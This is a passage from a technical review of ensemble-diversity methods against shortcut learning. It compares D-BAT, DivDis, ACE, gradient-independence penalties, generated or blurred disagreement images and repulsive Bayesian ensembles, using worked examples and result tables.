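| 0 | 74.6 | 73.2 |

Each method was most accurate at the rate the theory predicts, but using the other method's best rate lowered accuracy by less than two points. The 30-point drop may therefore be specific to small networks and stacked pictures. Accuracy depended much more on having some photographs that break the shortcut than on having the right number of them.

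### Disagreement alone is not enough

Even with a suitable mix rate, the unlabelled data cannot determine which alternative the second member learns. A large network can fit the source labels and still give almost any answers elsewhere. Suppose there are four unlabelled images and the correct answers are 0101. The seven patterns 0000, 1111, 1010, 0011, 1100, 0110 and 1001 agree with one another on at most two images, so they are as diverse as either method could ask, but none of them gets more than two images right. Using a construction from coding theory, Benoit and colleagues extend this to larger sets: for N unlabelled images there can be 2N − 1 diverse hypotheses, none better than chance. (The construction does not exist for every N, but it does for any power of two.)

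What members learn depends on the network's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. To measure this, Benoit and colleagues trained two new networks on a trained member's answers, from different random starts, and counted how often the two agreed on further images. Networks agree more when the answers follow a pattern that they learn easily. On a CIFAR-10 task with a planted shortcut, agreement was 83% for the true labels and 63% when the labels outside the source data were random. It was 82% for the answers of D-BAT members and 81% for those of DivDis members, so these members had learned patterns that are easy for the network. Their accuracy was still only 60.1% and 57.3%, because the patterns were not the intended one.

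### Choice of network and pretraining

Pretraining a network, or training it on other data first, changes which patterns it learns easily. Benoit and colleagues compared ten combinations of network and pretraining, eight of which used the ImageNet photographs. The table shows six of them. A ViT is a vision transformer, and MAE, DINO and MoCo-v2 are ways of pretraining without labels. The figures are average accuracy on Office-Home and worst-group accuracy on the version of Waterbirds where the background always matches the bird in the source data.

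| Network, pretraining | Office-Home: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis | Waterbirds: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, labels | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 |
| ResNet50, labels | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| ViT, MAE | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 |
| ViT, DINO | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 |
| ResNet50, MoCo-v2 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 |
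| ResNet50, none | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 |

The best choice beat the second-best by 10 to 21 points, and the best network for one dataset was not the best for the other. Accuracy on ImageNet was also a poor guide, since the ViT with MAE pretraining was the most accurate there but did not come first in any of these tests.

On Office-Home, ordinary training has a gap of 14.7 points between its two best networks, nearly as large as D-BAT's 17.3. Most of the difference therefore comes from the quality of the pretrained network, whether or not members disagree. Waterbirds gives much better evidence that disagreement training itself depends on the network. Ordinary training gives almost the same score for the two networks pretrained with labels, but DivDis reaches 70.5% with one and 22.7% with the other.

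Training more members did not close the gaps. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT's second member scored 57.1%, and the third, fourth and fifth each scored about 45%. DivDis stayed between 48.4% and 51.7% with two to five heads, and with up to 64 heads its best head got worse. Benoit and colleagues suspect that the loss is hard to minimise when averaged over so many pairs, and suggest penalising the most similar pair instead. Additional members are more likely to help when there are more hypotheses to find. Four heads beat two on Lee and colleagues' four-picture images, which had four planted features, while Waterbirds has only two obvious ones.

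### The best network depends on the unlabelled data

Benoit and colleagues also showed that changing only the unlabelled data can reverse which network is better. They split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and used two artificial shortcuts, one that a simple fully connected network learns easily and one that a ResNet18 learns easily. Both shortcuts predicted all of the roughly 12,000 source labels. They then trained D-BAT with two different unlabelled sets of about 24,000 images and tested it on new images of the same kind:

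| Unlabelled data | Fully connected network | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network's shortcut always wrong, ResNet18's wrong half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet18's shortcut always wrong, fully connected network's wrong half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT's second member contradicts the first, so it does well when the first member's shortcut is wrong on every unlabelled image. The same data can have a mix rate of 1 for one network and 0.5 for another, because the networks start from different shortcuts. A vision transformer and a ResNet18 also did better with different unlabelled data, although the transformer still reached 68.1% with the data that suited the ResNet18.

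This experiment is deliberately adversarial and covers only D-BAT, so it shows that a reversal can happen but not how often. It is still a reason to estimate the mix rate for the network in use, because a rate from someone else's experiment on the same data may not apply.

### How ACE selects inputs for disagreement

Daniels and colleagues designed their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), for data whose mix rate is only roughly known. DivDis and D-BAT apply their losses to every unlabelled input, while ACE applies its loss only to the inputs where disagreement is most plausible. The user supplies a lower bound on the mix rate, such as 0.1.

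With two heads and two classes, there are two patterns of disagreement: the first head answers 0 and the second 1, or the reverse. After computing the ordinary loss on a batch of source data, ACE processes a batch of unlabelled data as follows:

1. For every input and each pattern, multiply the probabilities that the heads give to the answers in the pattern. The product is that input's score for the pattern.
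2. For each pattern, select the k inputs with the highest scores. If the lower bound is divided equally between the patterns, k is half the bound times the batch size, rounded down.
3. Treat the pattern as the correct labels for the selected inputs, and train both heads on them with cross-entropy. Labels that come from the model's own predictions are called pseudo-labels.

Take a batch of four pictures and a bound of 0.5, so that k = 1. Early in training, both heads mostly follow the digit, but the second is less sure when the object doesn't match:

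| Picture | P(truck), first head | P(truck), second head | Score for car, truck | Score for truck, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero above car | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Zero above truck | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| One above car | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| One above truck | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Both heads still give the same answer on every picture, but the two mismatched pictures already have the highest scores. For the picture of a digit 0 above a truck, ACE trains the first head to answer "car" and the second to answer "truck". It swaps these answers for the picture of a digit 1 above a car. It doesn't train the heads to disagree on the two matched pictures.

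The early scores are unreliable, so ACE starts with a bound of zero and raises it in equal steps after each pass through the data. By the time it selects many inputs, the heads have begun to specialise. In Daniels and colleagues' tests on data with low mix rates, this schedule greatly improved the results when the final bound was 0.5.

They argue that firm pseudo-labels have two other advantages. Training on them makes predictions more confident, which moves the boundary between classes away from regions with many inputs. The pseudo-labels also give each head a fixed target at every step, so both heads can train together, which was unstable with D-BAT.

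An equal split between the patterns is wrong for some data. In the version of CelebA used to test ACE with a mix rate of 0.5, one pattern covers 49% of the photographs and the other 1%. For such data, ACE can rank all combinations of input and pattern together and select those with the highest scores. Selecting separately for each pattern worked better on the balanced datasets, while joint selection worked better on the unbalanced ones. If only one pattern can occur, as in the test on tampered measurements, ACE can leave out the other.

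### When the correct pair has the lowest loss

Daniels and colleagues argue that the correct hypotheses should always achieve the lowest possible value of a disagreement loss. In statistics, a loss that meets this kind of condition is a proper scoring rule. They prove when each method meets it for two hypotheses:

- D-BAT does when the mix rate is 1.
- DivDis's mutual information does when the mix rate equals the independence value, which is 0.5 for balanced classes.
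- ACE does whenever the true share of each disagreement pattern is at least as large as the assumed lower bound.

ACE's condition has the advantage of covering a range of mix rates. If 30% of inputs are mismatched and the bound is 0.1, the correct pair can reach zero loss by ranking the inputs perfectly, so that all the selected inputs are mismatched. With a bound of 0.5, ACE has to select some matched inputs, on which the correct pair disagrees with the pseudo-labels.

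Meeting the condition does not guarantee that training finds the correct pair. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training also meets it, because two identical digit readers and the correct pair both have zero source loss. ACE with a bound of zero is ordinary training, so a low bound is safe but pushes the heads apart less.

The proof also treats the unlabelled data as one set, but ACE selects inputs within each batch. In the image experiments, each batch had 64 unlabelled images, so a bound of 0.1 selects three per pattern. If the true mix rate is also 0.1, a batch contains 3.2 images of each pattern on average, but by chance more than a third of batches contain fewer than three of a given pattern. In those batches, ACE selects at least one image that lacks the pattern. A bound slightly below the estimated mix rate, or a larger batch, would make such errors less common.

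### ACE compared with DivDis and D-BAT

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets where the shortcut predicts every source label: a two-dimensional toy problem, digits stacked with clothing, MNIST-CIFAR, and versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They trained each method three times at each of five mix rates for the target data (0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), and ran ACE with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5. They scored each method by how much it improved the accuracy of both heads over ordinary training, judging one head on the intended label and the other on the shortcut.

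The results mostly followed the theory. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, and both got worse as the rate moved away from those values. ACE with a bound of 0.1 was the best method at a mix rate of 0.1, though its accuracy fell as the rate rose. ACE with a bound of 0.5 was the best method at rates of 0.5 and above, beating D-BAT even at 1, but it did poorly at rates below 0.5. Setting ACE's bound too low therefore does less harm than setting it too high.

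They also retested all the methods on the original Waterbirds, which has some mismatched source pictures. The figures are accuracies in per cent, with the variation between runs for the last column:

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
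| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |

ACE with the higher bound leads DivDis by 3.2 points in the worst group, well within the variation between DivDis's runs. Its lead in background accuracy is clearer, at almost 18 points. One of its heads learned the background much more cleanly, which matters if the aim is to cover both hypotheses.

D-BAT's average accuracy of 60.2% on Waterbirds here is hard to reconcile with the 88.7% that Pagliardini and colleagues reported. The weight on the agreement loss may explain part of the gap. Daniels and colleagues used 0.15, although they note that D-BAT's developers had found values between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective. Daniels and colleagues chose their weights without target labels, which is realistic but disadvantages D-BAT, because their tuning loss is a poor guide for D-BAT when the mix rate is below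 1. When they trained the first member on background labels, D-BAT's average accuracy rose to 89.6%, probably because a clean background classifier is a better model to disagree with. DivDis also scored below the 81.0% worst-group accuracy that Lee and colleagues had reported.

Daniels and colleagues have a stake in the comparison because a patent on ACE is pending, the company Aligned AI partly funded the work, and two of the six authors are affiliated with the company. They also used the test labels to decide which head was the bird classifier and which was the background classifier. They did this for every method, so it should not favour ACE much, but the figures are what someone could achieve after identifying the right head. Benoit and colleagues likewise assumed that the user can always pick the best member.

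### Estimating the mix rate

Daniels and colleagues suggest estimating the mix rate by training ACE with a range of lower bounds and comparing the losses on held-out data. Because ACE averages its loss over the selected inputs, the loss should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, and then rise.

Suppose 20 of 100 held-out pictures are mismatched, ten for each pattern, and the correct pair gives its answers a probability of 0.9. A bound of 0.1 selects five pictures per pattern, all of them mismatched, with an average loss of 0.21. A bound of 0.4 selects 20 per pattern, ten of which are matched pictures on which one head contradicts its pseudo-label. Each of these ten has a loss of 2.41, so the average rises to 1.31. In practice the rise may be smaller, because heads trained with the higher bound will have adapted to it.

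They tried this on four image datasets, varying both the total bound and the bound for the rarer pattern. The loss indicated the true mix rate very clearly on the two stacked datasets and moderately well on Waterbirds and CelebA. They take the highest bound whose loss is roughly in the lowest fifth. They admit that they chose this threshold knowing the true mix rates and test accuracies, so it may not work elsewhere. The search also needs many training runs.

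A small random sample of labelled target data gives a more direct estimate of the mix rate. If an ordinary network relies entirely on the shortcut, its error rate on the target data is, by definition, the mix rate. With 100 labels and a true rate of 0.2, the estimate will usually fall between 0.12 and 0.28. The network also makes mistakes unrelated to the shortcut, which inflate the estimate, so a cautious user of ACE would set the bound below the estimate.

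Researchers can then use the estimate to choose a loss. DivDis suits mix rates near the independence value, D-BAT suits rates near 1, and ACE with a low bound is better when mismatched inputs are rare. Benoit and colleagues also propose combining the losses in proportions that depend on the estimate, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable mix rate. But to collect such data, someone must already suspect what the shortcut is.

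### Disagreement over irrelevant features

Even with the correct mix rate, members may disagree about the wrong thing. Like a DivDis head, an ACE head that can tell target pictures from source pictures could classify source pictures by digit and target pictures by brightness. If half the target pictures are bright, regardless of digit and object, ACE's loss with a bound of 0.5 could fall to zero without either head learning anything about objects. The problem would not show up in the held-out loss, because the brightness rule works just as well on new target pictures.

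Daniels and colleagues call this a basic limitation of ACE. They suggest, but did not test, adding a penalty from domain adaptation that makes the network's internal features similar for source and target data, so that a head cannot easily tell which dataset an input comes from. Lee and colleagues limit the problem by assuming that source and target data contain the same kinds of input in different proportions. The safest unlabelled data therefore come from the same cameras, hospitals or websites as the source data and differ mainly in how often the shortcut and the intended feature occur together.

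## Inducing diversity without data from the target distribution

Developers often train a model before they know where people will use it. For example, a hospital group may want a tumour classifier that also works at clinics it has yet to open, so no images from those clinics exist. DivDis and D-BAT then have no suitable images on which to train models to disagree. Developers could use spare source images instead, but if the shortcut predicts every source label, those images have a mix rate of zero, at which both methods do no better than chance.

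One substitute is to train members to respond to different changes in the source inputs. Another is to alter or generate images and train members to disagree on those. (Disagreement on hard training examples and blocking the weight directions that other members use also need no target data, but they matter mainly for large networks.)

### Members that respond to different changes

A model's input gradient lists how quickly its output changes with each input value. If a classifier uses only the digit in MNIST-CIFAR, the gradient's entries for the object's pixels are zero. Two ensemble members with similar gradients on the source images probably use similar features.

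Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, call members f and g locally independent at an input if the small step that raises g's output most leaves f's output unchanged. That step points along g's gradient, and a step of ε∇g changes f by about ε∇f · ∇g, which is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. Their method therefore penalises the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients:

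total loss = sum of the members' source losses + λ × sum over pairs of the average cos²(∇fᵢ, ∇fⱼ)

The average is over the source inputs. The penalty is 0 for perpendicular gradients and 1 for gradients in the same or opposite directions, so reversing a member's answers does not lower it. Reversing them does not lower DivDis's mutual information either. The two measures are closely related, because when tiny Gaussian noise perturbs an input, the mutual information between the changes in the two outputs is −½ log(1 − cos²).

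Suppose each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, which both equal the label (1 or −1) in the source data. A linear member outputs ax₁ + bx₂, so its gradient is (a, b) at every input. All three of these pairs fit every source label:

| First gradient | Second gradient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

In the pair with no penalty, each model uses a different feature, so the two give opposite answers on the mismatched input (1, −1), even though no such input occurs in training. In this example, every perpendicular pair that fits the source labels also gives opposite answers on that input. For instance, models with gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 2) output 3 and 1 on (1, 1), but 1 and −3 on (1, −1).

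This result depends on the scale of the features. If x₂ is 10 or −10, the perpendicular pair (1, 0.2) and (−0.2, 1) fits the source labels, but both members' predictions follow x₂ on mismatched inputs. Ross and colleagues advise standardising the inputs first. They also note that D-dimensional inputs allow at most D locally independent members, because at most D directions can be mutually perpendicular.

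In their main experiment, they trained small networks on the half of each dataset nearest its centre and tested them on the outer half. The figures are AUCs, averaged over ten runs:

| Dataset | Random starts | Negative correlation learning | Local independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ionosphere | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Sonar | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| SPECTF | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
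| Electricity | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The gain is clear on the first two datasets and small or absent on the others. Ross and colleagues also used labelled points from the outer half to choose λ and the number of members, so the tuning used examples from the shifted distribution. When they split the data at random, the largest gain over random starts was 0.03.

The penalty helped more when data were scarce. With 1,000 training records from intensive care, it raised the AUC for predicting deaths from 0.684 to 0.711. With about a million records, the AUC was 0.750 with or without the penalty. This makes sense if a large dataset rules out most of the rival hypotheses.

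The small dataset also showed members learning different hypotheses. High creatinine in the blood is a sign of kidney failure, but ordinary networks tended to associate it with a lower risk of death, which confused the clinicians who looked at the results. Other measurements carried much of the same information as creatinine. When Ross and colleagues trained locally independent members, one of them associated high creatinine with a higher risk.

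### Gradient penalties on images

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, applied nearly the same idea to images, with the dot product of the gradients in place of the squared cosine. They justify it with a first-order approximation:

output at a new input ≈ output at a nearby training input + (new input − training input) · gradient

The source labels push members towards the same outputs on training inputs. If their gradients differ, their predictions diverge as inputs move away from the training data. (Some Bayesian methods also use differences between input gradients to repel members.)

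They tested the penalty on the kind of four-picture images that Lee and colleagues later used for DivDis. The upper bounds are the same, so the results are roughly comparable. The figures are again the best member's accuracy on each picture alone, in per cent:

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts, 32 members | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 | 62.7 |
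| Gradient penalty, 8 members | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 73.7 |
| Gradient penalty, 32 members | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 76.9 |
| Gradient penalty, 96 members | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 78.5 |
| DivDis with target images, 4 heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 | 73.5 |
| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 | 83.9 |

All 32 ordinary networks used only the MNIST digit. Eight members trained with the penalty did about as well on average as four DivDis heads that had access to unlabelled target images. Larger ensembles did better, but someone still has to find the right member among the 96.

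Teney and colleagues first trained members one after another, as D-BAT does, but each new member learned to use a different pixel of the same digit. Training the members together worked much better. D-BAT can train its members in sequence because a new member that uses a different pixel of the same digit still agrees with its predecessor on mismatched images, so the agreement loss stays high.

The gains on photographs were much smaller. In the Biased Activity Recognition dataset, the training and test photographs show the same activities in different places. The best of 64 members improved from 64.9% to 67.1% accuracy, but a penalty on the size of each member's gradient gave 67.0%, so diversity may not explain the gain. On PACS, which tests networks on a style of image missing from training, such as sketches, the best member improved from 82.9% to 84.2%. The members were small classifiers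 on top of a fixed pretrained network. For the activity photographs, Teney and colleagues chose the strength of every penalty using the test images.

### Gradients that point away from real images

Members can satisfy a gradient penalty without learning anything new. The earlier example could have a third input, a pixel that is black in every real image, so its value is always 0. Two members with gradients (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) would then have no penalty, since the dot product of their gradients is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Both would classify by x₁ and make identical predictions on every real image, because they differ only in how they use a pixel that never changes.

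Real images have many such directions. The images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, usually called the data manifold, and changing a single pixel normally moves an image off it. Ross and colleagues suggested comparing only the parts of the gradients that lie along the manifold. In the example, these parts are (1, 0, 0) for both members, and the penalty rises to 1.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) found this too difficult to train with small multilayer networks. They kept the ordinary squared-cosine penalty and added a second penalty on the squared distance between each gradient and its projection onto the manifold. They estimated the manifold with either principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, or a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them.

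On the four-picture images, eight members with the squared-cosine penalty alone averaged 63.0%, barely more than ordinary training, and even 1,024 members averaged only 71.9%. Many of these members relied on one or a few pixels. With the autoencoder's manifold penalty, eight members averaged 76.2%. The number of members needed seems to vary with the set-up, since eight members with the dot-product penalty reached only 64.2% in this paper but 73.7% in the 2021 experiments.

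Much of the final accuracy came from a second round of training, in which Teney and colleagues removed both penalties and trained each member further on partly masked images. Only the member with the largest gradient at a given pixel saw its original value, while the others received values from randomly chosen images. This replacement breaks the link between the pictures, and average accuracy rose to 84.8%, compared with 85.5% for networks trained on labelled data from the test conditions.

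However, the manifold was fitted to the training and test images together, so the method did use unlabelled target data. The two-feature example shows why this matters. All source points lie on the line x₁ = x₂, and projecting (1, 0) and (0, 1) onto that line turns both into (0.5, 0.5), so the correct pair looks identical. Source images are less restrictive, since the thickness of a digit can vary independently of the colour of a car, but a manifold fitted only to them could still remove the difference that members need to learn.

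This loss also can't be used to train a feature network that the members share. The network could copy the digit into two channels and let each member read a different one. The members' gradients with respect to the channels would then be (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal, even though both members depend on the digit. For the tumour images in Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues therefore trained linear classifiers on fixed features from an existing network. The best of 12 classifiers reached 68.4% with ordinary training, 74.6% with the gradient penalty and 81.6% when they also projected the gradients onto the manifold. Further training and combining members raised this to 82.5%.

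### Disagreement on generated images

A generator can supply the mismatched images that the source data lack. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image. They require generated images to resemble the real data and to be at least partly free of the shortcut. For MNIST-CIFAR, this means a recognisable zero above a recognisable truck. If the truck is too distorted, ensemble members can disagree about the distortion instead of the object.

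Scimeca and colleagues found that a generator trained only on matching features can produce mismatched ones if training stops early enough. Early in training, the generator produced many new combinations of features, but the images were poor. Later, the images looked realistic and some still had new combinations. With more training, it reproduced the source data almost perfectly and new combinations became rare.

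They measured this on drawings of coloured shapes, using a classifier trained on all combinations of features. A developer whose data contain only matching features could not train such a classifier, and so would find it harder to know when to stop. Scimeca and colleagues also used real images in which the shortcut did not hold to help choose the weight on the diversity loss.

They trained ensembles of 100 ResNet-18s and used 3,000 generated images for disagreement. Without a diversity loss, every member relied on colour for the shapes, ethnicity for the UTKFace photographs and pale skin for CelebA. The table gives the percentage of members that switched to another feature when the disagreement images were generated or real:

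| Diversity loss | Shapes: generated | Shapes: real | UTKFace: generated | UTKFace: real | CelebA: generated | CelebA: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 6 | 14 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy between members | 4 | 1 | 6 | 29 | 1 | 1 |
| KL divergence between members | 11 | 9 | 6 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Absolute distance from mean | 11 | 9 | 23 | 38 | 8 | 14 |
| Squared distance from mean | 7 | 16 | 17 | 37 | 9 | 12 |

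Scimeca and colleagues describe the results as largely comparable with those from real images, as they did in an earlier version, *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023). That is fair for the shapes, but on UTKFace real images moved more members with every loss, often several times as many.

The percentages may also overstate how much members learned. A member counts as using whichever feature it predicts best, even if it predicts all of them badly. With generated images and the absolute-distance loss, average accuracy on data like the CelebA source images fell from 85.7% to 65.9%, so some members may simply have become worse. Ensemble accuracy on the previously neglected features rose by only 0.45 to 8.2 points across the datasets and losses.

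Scimeca and colleagues argue that gradient penalties work less well when features occupy the same pixels, as colour and shape do. This is plausible, but the penalties can still separate some overlapping features. For example, if one member responds to the sum of a pixel's red and green values and another to their difference, their gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

### Disagreement on blurred images

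Altering source images is simpler than training a generator. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains heads to agree on clear satellite images and disagree on blurred ones. The goal is to detect unfamiliar images, so the heads need to become uncertain on those images rather than learn a particular alternative feature.

To choose the alteration, the researchers tested five independently trained networks on clear and altered images from EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs. They measured entropy, which is higher when the ensemble spreads its probability over more classes. Entropy was 0.08 on clear images, 0.10 after a 90° rotation, 0.65 with added noise and 0.75 with strong blur. They preferred blur to noise because blur removes fine detail but keeps the main colours and layout.

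During training, each image has a 30% chance of being blurred. Clear images contribute the usual cross-entropy loss, while blurred images have no label and contribute only to disagreement:

loss = average cross-entropy on clear images − 0.3 × Jensen–Shannon divergence on blurred images

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence of each head's prediction from the heads' mean prediction. It is zero when all heads agree. With two classes, if one head gives the first class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the divergence between the two heads is about 0.37.

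The heads share a fixed network that has already learned the source task. Three such networks with five heads each matched or outperformed a deep ensemble of five networks at detecting images from two other collections, UCM and AID. The three networks had about 38% fewer parameters than the ensemble and needed 40% fewer passes through a full network. However, some of their diversity comes from training the three networks independently.

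Blur would be a poor choice for separating a shortcut from the intended feature. A blurred image of a zero above a car still shows both, and both still indicate the same class. Forcing heads to disagree on such an image makes at least one of them wrong without training it to classify differently. The alteration has to change one feature while leaving the other recognisable. Replacing only the digit would do this, but the developer must already suspect that the digit is a shortcut.

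### Assumptions compared with using real target data

These methods still rely on outside information of various kinds, at least in the experiments so far:

| Method | Pretrained features | Generator or manifold model | Use of data beyond the source distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | used for photographs | none | to tune the penalty and select a member |
| Gradient penalty with manifold | used for photographs | autoencoder or principal components | also to estimate the manifold of the four-picture images |
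| Generated images | not required | diffusion model | to tune the diversity loss |
| Blurred images | network trained on the source task | none | none in training |

Benoit and colleagues state that disagreement on unlabelled data outperforms gradient penalties by a large margin. The Camelyon17 results, where DivDis and D-BAT both scored above 90%, are consistent with this. But the gradient method kept its features fixed while the other two trained whole networks, so some of the gap may come from that difference rather than from the unlabelled data. On the four-picture images, the gradient penalty did at least as well as DivDis.

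Experiments that change only the disagreement images give cleaner evidence. Real images were clearly better than generated ones on UTKFace. D-BAT's gain on MNIST-CIFAR was much smaller when the unlabelled images contained no cars or trucks. When the intended feature is hard to learn, ensemble members seem to need disagreement images that show it clearly. So far, real target data have provided such images more reliably than the substitutes have.

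## Repulsive ensembles and Bayesian inference with particles

Developers have to tune the weight of a disagreement loss, which controls how strongly it pushes ensemble members apart. Bayesian inference offers a principle for setting the amount of diversity. It assigns every possible network a probability based on the training data, and ensemble members should differ about as much as networks sampled from that distribution. Repulsive ensembles approximate such a sample by training several networks together and pushing similar ones apart.

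### The posterior over networks

Write w for all the weights of a network and D for the training data. The prior, p(w), describes how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give the posterior:

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) × product over all examples of p(yₙ | xₙ, w)

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and p(yₙ | xₙ, w) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label of example n. A network has a high posterior probability if its weights were plausible to begin with and it predicts the labels well. The Bayesian prediction for a new input is the average of all possible networks' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

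Much of this resembles ordinary training. The log posterior is log p(w) minus the network's total cross-entropy, plus a constant, so lowering the loss raises the log posterior. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, log p(w) acts as weight decay.

Nobody can compute the average over all networks exactly when each has millions of weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) moves through the space of weights and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It is the usual reference for small networks, but it takes a lot of compute. Particle methods instead represent the posterior by a handful of networks, called particles, which are the members of an ensemble.

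A deep ensemble already resembles particle-based inference, since each member is trained to increase the log posterior from its own random start. But every member moves towards a peak, and nothing makes the members' spread match that of the posterior. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (D'Angelo and Fortuin, 2021) adds a second term to the update to correct this.

### Climbing the posterior and moving apart

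Imagine a very large cloud of particles whose density at w is ρ(w). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the cloud is from the posterior. It is the average of log ρ(w) − log p(w | D) over the particles, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. To reduce it as directly as possible, each particle should move with velocity

∇ log p(w | D) − ∇ log ρ(w)

The first term moves the particle toward higher posterior density, and the second moves it away from crowded regions. Movement stops when the two terms cancel everywhere, which happens when the particles' distribution matches the posterior.

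With only n particles, ρ has to be estimated. A kernel density estimate puts a smooth bump on each particle and averages the bumps:

ρ(w) ≈ (1/n) × Σⱼ k(w, wⱼ), with k(w, wⱼ) = exp(−d²/2h²)

Here d is the distance between w and wⱼ, and the bandwidth h is the width of the bumps. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives D'Angelo and Fortuin's update with step size ε:

change in wᵢ = ε × [∇ log p(wᵢ | D) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)]

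All gradients are with respect to wᵢ. For this kernel, ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) = −(wᵢ − wⱼ) × k(wᵢ, wⱼ)/h², so the subtracted term pushes wᵢ directly away from wⱼ. Leaving out that term gives an ordinary deep ensemble.

Their work builds on Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which Liu and Wang introduced in 2016. Its update is

change in wᵢ = ε × (1/n) × Σⱼ [k(wⱼ, wᵢ) × ∇ log p(wⱼ | D) + ∇ⱼk(wⱼ, wᵢ)]

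where ∇ⱼ is the gradient with respect to wⱼ. The second part again repels. The first part averages the gradients of all the particles, giving more weight to near neighbours, so each particle climbs partly in the direction that suits the others. D'Angelo and Fortuin object that this can mislead a particle when its neighbours are climbing different peaks, or when there are so many weights that the kernel no longer measures similarity well. Their own rule uses each particle's own gradient.

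### What the gradient flow proves

A gradient flow is a path of steepest descent. Here a whole distribution moves, so "steepest" depends on how we measure the distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another. In a Wasserstein gradient flow of the KL divergence, the distribution moves so that the divergence falls as fast as possible for the distance travelled.

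The velocity above gives exactly this flow, and the posterior is the only distribution that the flow leaves unchanged. The strength of the repulsion term is therefore fixed, and changing it changes the distribution that the particles approach.

D'Angelo and Fortuin state the result for infinitely many particles, where the density estimate becomes exact. The bandwidth must also shrink as the number of particles grows, because bumps of fixed width blur the density however many there are. With a standard normal posterior and h² fixed at 0.5, infinitely many particles would settle at a variance of 0.5 instead of 1, since the rule matches the blurred cloud to the posterior. The result also requires small steps and training until the particles stop moving. An ensemble of five or ten networks is far from this limit, so the theorem explains where the rule comes from but does not guarantee that it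 works well in practice.

### Two particles and the choice of bandwidth

An example with one weight shows how much the bandwidth matters. Let the posterior be a standard normal distribution, so that the gradient of its logarithm is −w, and place two particles at a and −a. They are 2a apart, so the kernel between them is k = exp(−2a²/h²). Each particle's kernel with itself is 1, and both values enter the sum that normalises the repulsion. The particle at a moves in proportion to

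−a + (2a/h²) × k/(1 + k)

The first term pulls it towards zero and the second pushes it outwards. They balance when k/(1 + k) = h²/2, which gives

a² = (h²/2) × log[(2 − h²)/h²]

At h² = 0.5, this is 0.25 × log 3, or about 0.27, and the particles settle near ±0.52. At h² = 1, the logarithm is zero and both particles collapse to 0. The same happens at any wider bandwidth, because k is at most 1 and the push is therefore at most a/h², which cannot exceed the pull when h² is 1 or more.

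For SVGD, the same calculation gives a balance at k = h²/(h² + 2). The two rules lead to these values of a:

| h² | Kernel-density rule | SVGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.90 |

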